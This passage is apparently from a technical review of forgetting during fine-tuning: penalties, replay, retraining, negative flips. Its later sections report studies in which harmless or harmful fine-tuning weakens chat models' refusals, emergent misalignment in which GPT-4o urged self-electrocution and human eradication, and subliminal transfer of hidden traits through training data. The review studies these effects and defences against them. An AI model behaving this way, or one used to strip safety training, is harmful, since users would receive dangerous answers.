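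Other measurements have had mixed success. *Geometry Conflict* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained with plain SFT, EWC, replay or model merging. The size of the update predicted forgetting poorly. A measure of how badly new updates fit the model's current state did better, with a rank correlation of 0.59 in absolute value. Properties of the base model alone seem less useful. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), the geometry of a model's final representations and output matrix did little to predict how much it would forget after training on code or maths.

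How much a skill improved in earlier training may better predict how much of it is forgotten. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared seven benchmark scores before and after the post-training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The skills that had improved most, such as instruction following, maths and coding, tended to lose most in later fine-tuning. The correlations between gain and loss were 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 in three models and 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. Both gain and loss are calculated from the assistant's score before fine-tuning, so errors in that score inflate the correlation, but the differences between skills were often large. Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score rose from 15.6% to 85.3% in post-training, then fell to 68.1% after fine-tuning on the news passages. Its score on difficult science questions changed by less than two points at each stage.

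### Predicting forgetting and preventing it

Even if KL correlated perfectly with forgetting, that wouldn't show that penalising KL prevents forgetting. In ParityMNIST, KL varied mainly with the training method, labels and learning rate. A penalty can lower KL by stopping the model from learning, and it can fail to preserve the model's answers to other inputs.

Trials of KL penalties are also inconsistent. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the news passages, a KL penalty reduced the drop in maths performance from 13.4 points to 1.1, but the score on the new facts fell from 44.6% to 37.4%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.9% on instruction following with the penalty and 68.1% without it. Chavan and colleagues' penalty also failed on finance data. A developer can use KL, which takes little compute to measure, as a warning when comparing similar runs on one task, but still needs to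 test the earlier abilities directly.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation keeps the training targets close to the model instead of adding a distance penalty. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and an example answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training brings the student's token probabilities closer to the teacher's. This trains the student on-policy without a reward, provided the model learns well from examples in its prompt.

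On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them when given an example answer. Self-distillation uses the model with the example answer as the teacher. The teacher's outputs had a divergence of 0.68 nats from the base model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The 0.68 figure describes the teacher, not the trained student. But when the researchers trained one model on three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while with SFT, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began.

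*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar method to programming problems and reports a better trade-off between learning and retention than GRPO. SFT on the initial teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more than on-policy self-distillation. This is consistent with the poor results for Self-SFT, where the training answers also became outdated as the model changed.

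But fresh samples aren't always necessary. Padmanabhan and colleagues used self-distillation on existing documents. Their teacher predicts a sentence after reading the preceding ones, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing that context. They compared methods at learning rates that lowered instruction-following, maths and coding scores by at most about five points each. On the news passages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about the new facts rose from 15.5% before training to 44.2% with this method and 36.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Although the model didn't write the documents, its own predictions supplied a full probability distribution at every token, which carries much more information than a few sampled answers. When they instead had the model rephrase the documents once and used ordinary fine-tuning on the rephrased versions, its instruction-following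 score fell to 63.9%, slightly worse than the 65.8% after training on the originals.

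## Comparisons with full retraining and replay

Penalties are mostly for developers who can't use the earlier data or lack the computing power to train on it again. A developer with both can retrain on all the data, and penalties are meant to match the results of that full retraining.

### Three ways to use the earlier data

Full retraining can start from random parameters (retraining from scratch) or from the base model (continued joint training). Replay also starts from the base model, but old data make up only part of its training mix.

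Van de Ven and colleagues report that continuing to train an existing model on old and new data together, known as joint training, often gives unsatisfactory results. Companies therefore tend to retrain from scratch periodically, despite the expense. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) found that ordinary joint training from an existing model takes about as long to converge as training from scratch. It also found that a modified optimisation process matched the accuracy of retraining with 2.7 times less computation. The method still keeps all the old data, so it reduces only the computation.

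Retraining normally gives every example equal weight, which protects the earlier data but leaves a few corrections with little influence. In the two-parameter model, it removed only about half of the error on the new example. Repeating the example changes the balance:

| Copies of the new example | New error left | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.94 |

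Even with 100 copies, the old loss rises only about 1/26 as much as in plain fine-tuning, because training on the old examples still shifts the correction to the parameter that few of them use. A large network has enough parameters to memorise isolated examples, so its new errors may not stay as large as in the first row. But when Zhu and colleagues drew training batches at random, BERT learned only about half of the corrections.

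### Continued pretraining and training from scratch

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, on general text. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer can add a large new dataset without repeating this stage. They took a 405-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and trained it further on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, another English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. They kept the total number of tokens fixed, so each token replayed from the Pile replaced a new one.

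| Share of replay | English: old loss / new loss | German: old loss / new loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 / 2.50 | 3.56 / 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 / 2.50 | 2.83 / 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 / 2.51 | 2.57 / 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 / 2.51 | 2.46 / 1.13 |
| 25% | not run | 2.33 / 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 / 2.54 | 2.24 / 1.22 |
| Retraining from scratch on both datasets | 2.17 / 2.53 | 2.26 / 1.25 |

The loss on the Pile, the old data, was 2.17 before the new training. Using 1% replay removed two thirds of the rise in this loss when the new data were English, but only about half when they were German, which differs more from the Pile. With 50% replay, the losses on both the Pile and the German data were slightly lower than after retraining from scratch. A model with 10 billion parameters also matched retraining when the new data were English.

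Continued training used 300 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion for full retraining. For German, it used 200 billion, compared with 500 billion. These savings depend on already having the base model, since training it used another 300 billion tokens.

Part of the forgetting came from the learning rate, which developers usually lower to a small value by the end of pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues had to raise it and lower it again for the model to learn the new data well, and the higher they raised it, the more the model forgot. Keeping the rate low reduces forgetting, but the model then learns less German.

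Later work supports replay and refines how much to use. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average loss over three tasks fell from 1.47 without replay to 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%, so most of the improvement came from the first 25%. *Replay on Demand* (2026) does not fix the share of replay in advance. It selects training examples from the old and new data together, based on estimates of how much the loss on each example can still fall, and it replays more as forgetting appears. It balanced learning and retention as well as or better than fixed shares did.

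### Penalties and retraining on the same benchmark

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared penalties, replay and retraining directly in *TiC-LM*. They divided web pages from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 monthly collections. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the oldest month, then on each later month in turn. One version used EWC, and another used Learning without Forgetting, implemented here as a KL penalty for diverging from the previous month's model. They compared the results with seven models trained from scratch at intervals of about two years, each on all the months available at the time.

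Replaying a fixed share of old data, with a learning rate that fell over the months, nearly matched the retrained series while using 2.6 times less computation. Versions that relied only on a penalty or a different optimiser stopped improving and forgot more. The gap between replay and penalties was even wider in the hardest of Hsu and colleagues' digit tests.

The retrained series is a weaker standard than it could be, because each model was up to two years out of date by the time the next one replaced it. Retraining every month at the same scale would have taken about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the 440 billion in the longer continual runs.

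Li and colleagues also tried giving every month an equal share of the training tokens, as retraining does. By the last month, new text made up less than 1% of the tokens, and the model learned the new months much less well. Reserving half the tokens for the current month worked better.

Replay improved predictions on more stable subjects, such as mathematics, but worsened them on fast-changing ones, such as Stack Overflow answers and the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library. Some of what a model forgets is out of date, but a retention measure that includes every old answer still counts losing it as damage.

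### How little replay is enough

The new datasets in these studies contain billions of tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) studied much smaller datasets, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens from each of 12 sources, including scientific papers, emails and computer code. They fine-tuned all the weights of models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on mixtures containing 0% to 5% pretraining data. They stopped each of their 1,500 runs at its lowest loss on held-out text from the new source.

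A single formula predicted the loss on pretraining data after fine-tuning, with an average error of about 0.5%:

old loss after = old loss before + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct new tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining data in the mixture. Bethune and colleagues fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β separately for each source. Forgetting rises with D, because a larger dataset takes more steps to learn, and falls with N. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.

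For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. With p at 1%, the middle term shrinks by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or about 4. The formula then predicts these rises in old loss after training on 30 million tokens of papers:

| Model | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.07 |

By Bethune and colleagues' own constants, 1% replay removes 96% of the middle term for mathematics exercises, which differ greatly from the pretraining data, but only 51% for Wikipedia. Their summary, that 1% prevents forgetting, is therefore too strong for some sources. Replay also can't remove the constant E, which is about 0.05 for every source. They attribute E to the fine-tuning learning rate, which is higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and undoes some of the benefit of that last stage. Even further training on only pretraining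 data would raise the loss slightly.

The replay hardly affected the loss on new text. On a small set of emails, a little replay lowered that loss by reducing overfitting, but too much left the model too few emails to learn from.

Replaying old text as 1% of the training data also requires very little stored text. One run reached its best point after 1,800 steps of 32 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, so it had replayed only about 600,000 tokens. When the new dataset was large and the stored sample small, the model saw the same stored passages many times and overfitted to them, which weakened the protection against forgetting.

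Replaying a small share of the earlier data can fail when that share contains too few examples. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studied robot-control models that learn one task after another. With replay from a store of 1,000 samples, about 20% of the data, the models forgot little or nothing. With only 10 samples, or 0.2%, every model forgot, though those with the most pretraining forgot less.

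The scaling law describes average loss on general text, and this average can stay low even if the model loses a particular skill. The law also covers learning a new kind of text rather than replacing an old answer. When a developer wants to replace an answer, the replayed data may contain the fact they want to change.

### Retraining also breaks individual answers

Full retraining usually preserves average accuracy on the earlier data, but individual answers can change. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same image classifier twice on ImageNet, changing only the random initialization. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, yet 6.44% of the test images were negative flips, meaning that the first model got them right and the second got them wrong. Nearly as many changed from wrong to right.

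Requiring that no old answer change is a stricter standard than full retraining meets. Many sets of parameters have the same average error but fail on different images, and nothing directs an independent training run to the old set.

To reduce flips, Yan and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the old and new models' outputs. Ordinary distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs, also copies the old model's mistakes. Their version, focal distillation, gives each image a weight of 6 if the old model classified it correctly and 1 otherwise. They measured the distance with either KL divergence or the squared difference between the models' raw scores, before these are converted into probabilities.

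| Training the second model | Error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Score distance, equal weight on all images | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Score distance, only images the old model got right | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Score distance, extra weight on those images | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| KL divergence, extra weight on those images | 30.63% | 2.50% |

The KL version removed 61% of the flips and raised the error rate by about a third of a percentage point. It worked only when the probabilities were strongly flattened, which makes KL behave much like the score distance. Applying the penalty only to images the old model got right worked less well than applying it to all images. Yan and colleagues suggest that the new model needs training on the old model's outputs for every image to learn its behaviour.

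They also built the old and new models from 16 independently trained networks each, averaging the networks' outputs, with no penalty linking the two models. This reduced flips to 1.70% and the error rate to 25.98%. Averaging cancels much of the random variation between runs, but the developer must run 16 networks for every prediction.

A KL penalty had a larger downside when the update added information. In another test, the old model was trained on half of the images in each class and had an error rate of about 28.5%, while the new model was trained on all of the images.

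| Start of training | Penalty | Error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Old model | None | 24.92% | 3.28% |
| Random | KL | 25.20% | 2.89% |
| Old model | KL | 25.27% | 2.42% |

When training started from random weights, the penalty prevented flips on 1.09% of the images but raised the error rate by 1.55 percentage points. This is a poor trade unless an error on an image the old model got right is worse than an ordinary mistake, as it may be when other software relies on the old answers. Starting from the old model also reduced flips, but it too gave a higher error rate than retraining from scratch.

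Adding new classes causes more flips, because they compete with the old ones. In the ImageNet experiments in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), retraining with added classes produced 9.15% negative flips, and focal distillation with KL reduced this only to 8.09%. The paper's method raises the new classes' scores during training and removes the bonus afterwards, which forces the network to recognise old classes by a wider margin. It also applies KL penalties towards both the old model and an independently retrained one, which takes an extra training run to produce. Flips fell to 6.09%, while the error rate over all classes barely changed (32.76% compared with 32.88%).

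### Flips in language-model updates

The same problem appears when developers update language models. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-Base on several classification tasks and then replaced it with other models. The larger BERT-Large was 0.35 points more accurate at recognising duplicate questions, but eight times that share of the test questions, 2.82%, were negative flips, which BERT-Base had classified correctly and BERT-Large got wrong.

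Xie and colleagues derived their KL penalty from the goal of an update without flips. They began with

minimise the loss on the task, subject to (share of negative flips) ≤ C

The share of negative flips changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The forward KL from the old model therefore replaced it, and the constraint became a penalty in the loss. During training, the penalty applied only to examples that were currently negative flips, so it didn't preserve the old model's mistakes.

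| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy: plain / with KL | Negative flips: plain / with KL |
|---|---|---|
| New BERT-Base | 84.08% / 85.81% | 4.31% / 2.99% |
| BERT-Large | 86.06% / 87.33% | 4.57% / 2.91% |

Here the penalty reduced flips and improved accuracy. The runs with the penalty made six to eight passes through the data, compared with four to six for the runs without it, so longer training may explain part of the improvement. The result also varied by task. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the new BERT-Base had more flips with the penalty (4.32%) than without it (3.56%).

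For tasks with structured outputs, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that using the old model to re-rank the new model's candidate answers reduced flips much more than distillation or ensembles did. Re-ranking requires no change to training, but the developer has to keep running the old model.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer replaces the base model under a fine-tuned application. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for the new base model, then trained it further with a KL penalty at each token. The penalty pulled the adapter towards the new fine-tuned model where the adapter's most probable token was correct, and towards the old fine-tuned model where it was wrong.

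| Update and test | Accuracy: old / new / new with KL | Negative flips: new / new with KL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% / 72.9% / 79.5% | 10.3% / 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% / 78.0% / 77.9% | 3.1% / 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, school maths | 3.4% / 30.0% / 27.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% |

The Llama update improved accuracy by only 0.2 points but changed about a tenth of all answers from right to wrong. The penalty removed 41% of these flips. Some of this reduction reflects the higher accuracy, but the error rate fell by only 24%. In the maths test, where the old model was much weaker and had little worth preserving, matching it lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no flips.

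Flips also remain common in newer releases. Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They calculated flips as a share of the old model's correct answers, so their rates are higher than the rates above, which are shares of all answers. Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on a broad knowledge test, but got wrong 24.7% of the questions Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly. For Qwen3 compared with Qwen2.5, the rate was 29.3% on the same test but only 2.6% on school maths. The models answered the knowledge questions without written reasoning, and many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses.

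Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in one of three trials, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the fallback also discarded correct answers from the new model, which cancelled out the benefit.

### What each approach costs

Replay takes little storage. The 600,000 tokens in Bethune and colleagues' example fit in about 1.2 MB, whereas a copy of their smallest model takes about 82 MB at two bytes per parameter. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe parameter-distance penalties as a special case of replay that stores the old parameters instead of old data.

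The methods differ more in how much computation they need. Replaying old data at a 1% share adds about 1% to the number of examples in each pass, though Bethune and colleagues needed more steps to reach the best result as the share grew. They use the standard estimate that a full training step takes three times as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass for a KL penalty adds about a third. Riemer and colleagues give a higher figure of a half because they count the forward and backward passes as equal.

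None of these studies applies every approach to the same few corrections, so the table below combines results from different models and tests.

| Approach | Computation | Data needed | Accuracy on new examples | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The whole original training again | All earlier data | Good for large datasets; rare corrections need repeating | High on average, but individual answers change |
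| Continued joint training | 2.7 times less than retraining in one study | All earlier data | Similar to retraining | Similar on average, with somewhat fewer flips |
| Replay | From about 1% extra to several times plain fine-tuning | A varied sample of earlier data, or a substitute | Little affected by a share of 1% to 10% | Usually high; weaker for skills missing from the sample |
| Parameter-distance penalty | Little extra for L2, more for EWC | None for L2; earlier inputs for EWC | Usually falls as the penalty grows | Ranges from almost none to nearly complete |
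| KL penalty | About 1.3 times full fine-tuning | Suitable inputs, but no correct answers | Usually falls as the penalty grows | Ranges from almost none to nearly complete |

Full retraining takes about as much compute for one correction as for a thousand. A developer with access to the original data can therefore use a penalty or replay for urgent fixes, then include the saved corrections in the next full training run, repeated often enough for the model to learn them.

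## Loss of safety training after narrow fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually in one of the last stages before release. A customer who fine-tunes such a model rarely has the data from that stage, and ordinary benchmarks don't measure whether the model still refuses those requests afterward.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested two chat models on 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5. One pass through Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 91.8%.

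Mixing refusals into the training data, a form of replay, helped only partly. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 added refusals and 22.1% with 1,000. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes for the loss of safety, catastrophic forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, but didn't test either.

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless ones, or it may still represent it internally and comply anyway. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which is the case, using 138 versions of eight chat models fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the compliance rate on harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

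Before fine-tuning, the researchers had fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests. They applied the same probe unchanged to every fine-tuned model. At the last token of the request, it separated the two groups about as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

The activations did change a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, where the probe kept a median of 38% of its original separation in the models whose refusals had weakened and 87% in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87). A probe for request length, an unrelated property, also lost accuracy at this point, but its loss was much less closely related to the weakening of refusals.

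So fine-tuning hadn't erased the distinction. Similarly, in the EWC experiment, a network labelled nearly all the old digits as new ones but could still tell most of them apart. The models behaved as if they had forgotten how to handle harmful requests, but they still contained the information needed to do so. A probe can't show whether a model uses that information, though.

Safety training may be unusually easy to undo. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a capability task, in both orders. In all nine pairs, being trained first lowered performance on the safety task more than on the capability task. For example, training on school science questions lowered accuracy on a test of social bias by 43.5 points, while training on the bias test lowered the science score by only 1.0. None of these tasks measured refusals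 directly.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes it telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

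*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier alignment training, and *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes the effect as an instance of catastrophic forgetting. The loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning fits this explanation. The alternative explanation is that the model learns something new from the bad answers and applies it far too widely.

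To test whether narrow fine-tuning can cause misalignment without the loss of safety training, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. Training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance made this version and the ordinary one about equally misaligned. Training on correct advice about the same subjects didn't cause misalignment in either.

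Domingues and colleagues made a similar comparison in eight open models. They paired 12 harmful datasets with controls that had the same prompts but good answers, and trained on both in the same way. The controls caused almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor the amount of training can be the cause. But good answers are closer to what the model would have written, so the controls probably changed the model less, and forgetting could still be part of the cause.

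Narrow fine-tuning may bring back some tendencies from before a model's alignment training, but these explain little of its new behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned Qwen2.5 models with the original pretrained model, question by question. If fine-tuning had merely removed the alignment training, the misaligned models should have behaved like the pretrained one. The correlation between their harmlessness scores averaged only about 0.3, and on the two larger question sets most of the misaligned models' average scores differed significantly from the pretrained model's.

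Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence of a learned trait. They identified a direction in GPT-4o's activations associated with toxic characters in text. Adding this direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed the misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that narrow fine-tuning switches a model to a single evil persona. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts whose base-model activations were closer to those of the average training prompt drew more evil answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, though this figure uses the best layer in each case. Misalignment fell by about half when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. When they extracted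 a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

These results fit the linear theory of forgetting, in which training on a new example changes the model's output on an old input to the extent that the two overlap. Emergent misalignment therefore looks mainly like new learning that generalizes too broadly, while the loss of refusals after harmless training looks more like forgetting. Both can happen in the same training run.

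Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Such a quick recovery could mean that the aligned behaviour had only been hidden, but it is weaker evidence for this than it might seem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced similarly rapid recoveries largely to differences in answer length between the harmful and harmless data. When the lengths were equalised, the models could be made misaligned repeatedly.

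### Defences during fine-tuning

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They asked each model 24 open-ended questions on other subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. They also tested the narrow behaviour on 30 held-out questions from each training subject, because a good defence would preserve the behaviour that the customer is training the model to learn.

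The KL penalty compared the fine-tuned and base models' outputs on the training examples, with λ = 0.1. Mukhoti and colleagues had previously used the feature-distance penalty on image models. Two other defences supplied the bad trait during training, so that training would not have to encode it in the weights. One added an "evil" direction to the activations, and the other used a system prompt that told the model it was evil. Neither was used during testing.

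The last defence was to mix in ordinary instruction-following examples, equal to 5% of the dataset. Kaczér and colleagues either drew them at random or selected those on which already misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model. They left refusals out of the selected examples because refusals made the model's answers less coherent. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

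| Defence | Misaligned answers on other subjects | Incoherent answers on other subjects | Misaligned answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| "Evil" system prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random ordinary examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
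| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed 92% of the broad misalignment and nearly all the incoherence, but also almost half of the narrow behaviour. The selected examples reduced broad misalignment slightly more and left the narrow behaviour intact. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the KL penalty lowered broad misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8%, slightly better than the 4.5% reached with the selected examples. But the penalty also prevented more than half of the narrow behaviour, while the selected examples preserved over 90% of it.

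Kaczér and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. Each cell below gives the share of misaligned answers on other subjects, followed by the share on the training subject.

| KL strength | Insecure code | Medical advice | Legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% / 51.6% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 25.3% / 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% / 52.5% | 15.4% / 53.4% | 23.5% / 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% / 50.2% | 10.3% / 52.5% | 18.4% / 19.6% |
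| 0.1 | 0.4% / 25.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 3.0% / 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% / 7.5% | 0.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.6% |

For insecure code, a penalty strength of 0.03 removed 87% of the broad misalignment and kept nearly all the narrow behaviour. No strength did both for medical or legal advice, probably because the penalty acts directly on the bad answers in the training data and only indirectly on other subjects.

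The feature-distance penalty had no clear effect on either kind of misalignment at any of five strengths from 0.01 to 1. It was probably too weak to restrain training, so the result doesn't rule out feature penalties. *RefusalGuard* (2026) preserves only the safety-related components of the internal representations, and reports that this substantially improved safety after fine-tuning while the models still performed competitively on the new tasks.

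### What the defences cost on harmless tasks

A fine-tuning service would apply its defence to every customer, most of whom have harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues therefore built an arithmetic task that conflicts with the base model's usual behaviour by changing what the operators mean. If + and × swap meanings, for example, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 means (4 × 2) + (4 ÷ 2) − 2, which equals 8.

Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of arithmetic in which the operators had changed meanings. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The model learned the new rules under every other defence. On arithmetic with the usual meanings, the model scored 48.2% with the penalty and 37.0% without it.

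The nominal strength of the penalty doesn't explain such a complete failure. If the program averages both the loss and a forward KL over the tokens, a strength of 0.1 amounts to training towards a mixture of ten parts new label and one part old prediction, so the right answer would still get at least 91% of the probability. The program may have given the divergence more weight, or training may have ended before it could overcome the model's confidence in the usual rules.

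The KL penalty gave a better result on a more realistic task, question answering in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The base model answered no questions exactly right. Fine-tuning raised this to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. The answers are phrases copied from a passage, so the task may have required less change to the model's existing behavior than the altered arithmetic did. A KL penalty can therefore work on an unfamiliar subject, but it can cause problems when the task reverses answers the model used to give confidently.

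In a small reinforcement learning experiment on school maths, GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With KL penalties of strength 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy reached 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3% respectively. Adding the "evil" direction, the defence that best prevented misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, lowered accuracy the most, to 38.3% at the strength used in the main comparison. Mixing in 5% ordinary examples didn't impede learning.

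### Why parameter distance may favour broad misalignment

According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment requires a smaller parameter change than misalignment confined to one subject, and is a more stable solution. A KL penalty suppressed the general misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back.

If general misalignment is closer to θ0 than the narrow behaviour alone, a parameter-distance penalty could favour it, and a limit on distance could allow it while preventing the model from learning only the narrow behaviour. The two-parameter model has the same problem, since an L2 limit of 1.5 would allow the damaging fit and rule out the safer one, which is farther from θ0. A tighter limit would prevent both broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour, but it would also prevent most new learning.

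A KL penalty on prompts from unrelated subjects should work better, because it penalises the broad solution heavily and barely penalises the narrow one. Once the penalty is removed, nothing prevents the model from moving to the broad solution, which is shorter and more stable. A developer relying on this penalty would need to keep it in every later training run, or at least test the model's behaviour again afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues did not include a parameter-distance penalty in their comparison, so the claim that it tends to favour broad misalignment is a prediction.

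Ung and colleagues give another reason for caution about parameter distance. For a small movement d away from a minimum of the old loss, they use the bound

rise in old loss ≤ ½ · ρ · (length of d)²

where ρ is the steepest curvature of the old loss. They found higher values of ρ for two of their three safety tasks than for the capability tasks, and tasks with higher curvature were forgotten more. The same parameter distance may therefore allow more damage to safety training than to other abilities, so a developer who tunes the limit on ordinary benchmarks could set it too loosely.

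The bound is for the case where all the movement is in the worst direction. For the safer fit in the two-parameter model, ρ is 100 and the bound is 196, but the old loss rises by only 1.98. Curvature therefore limits the damage that moving a given distance can do, but it doesn't predict the damage from a particular run.

### KL penalties that fade during training

A KL penalty may not need to stay at full strength throughout fine-tuning. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty's timing in experiments on subliminal learning. This is when a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the trait doesn't appear in them. For example, a model told to love owls writes number sequences or solutions to maths problems. The researchers remove any text that mentions owls, then fine-tune a copy of the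 original model on the rest. The copy often becomes more likely to name owls as its favourite animal.

Their method, liminal training, applies a forward KL penalty at full strength during the first of three passes through the data, then reduces it steadily to zero. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on maths solutions, it cut the average rise in the probability of naming the target animal from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. Maths accuracy rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. The difference was larger in Llama-3-8B, which gained 7.3 points less with the penalty.

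They compared schedules on a more visible trait by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths solutions written in French, then questioning it in English.

| When the KL penalty applied | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then fading to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
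| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the penalty only in the first pass prevented nearly all the switching to French and kept about nine tenths of the gain in maths, while a constant penalty kept less than a third. The figures for French are averages over the whole of training, so the figure for a late penalty includes the two passes before it began, which puts it at a disadvantage. But the late penalty also did much worse on maths, which supports applying the penalty early.

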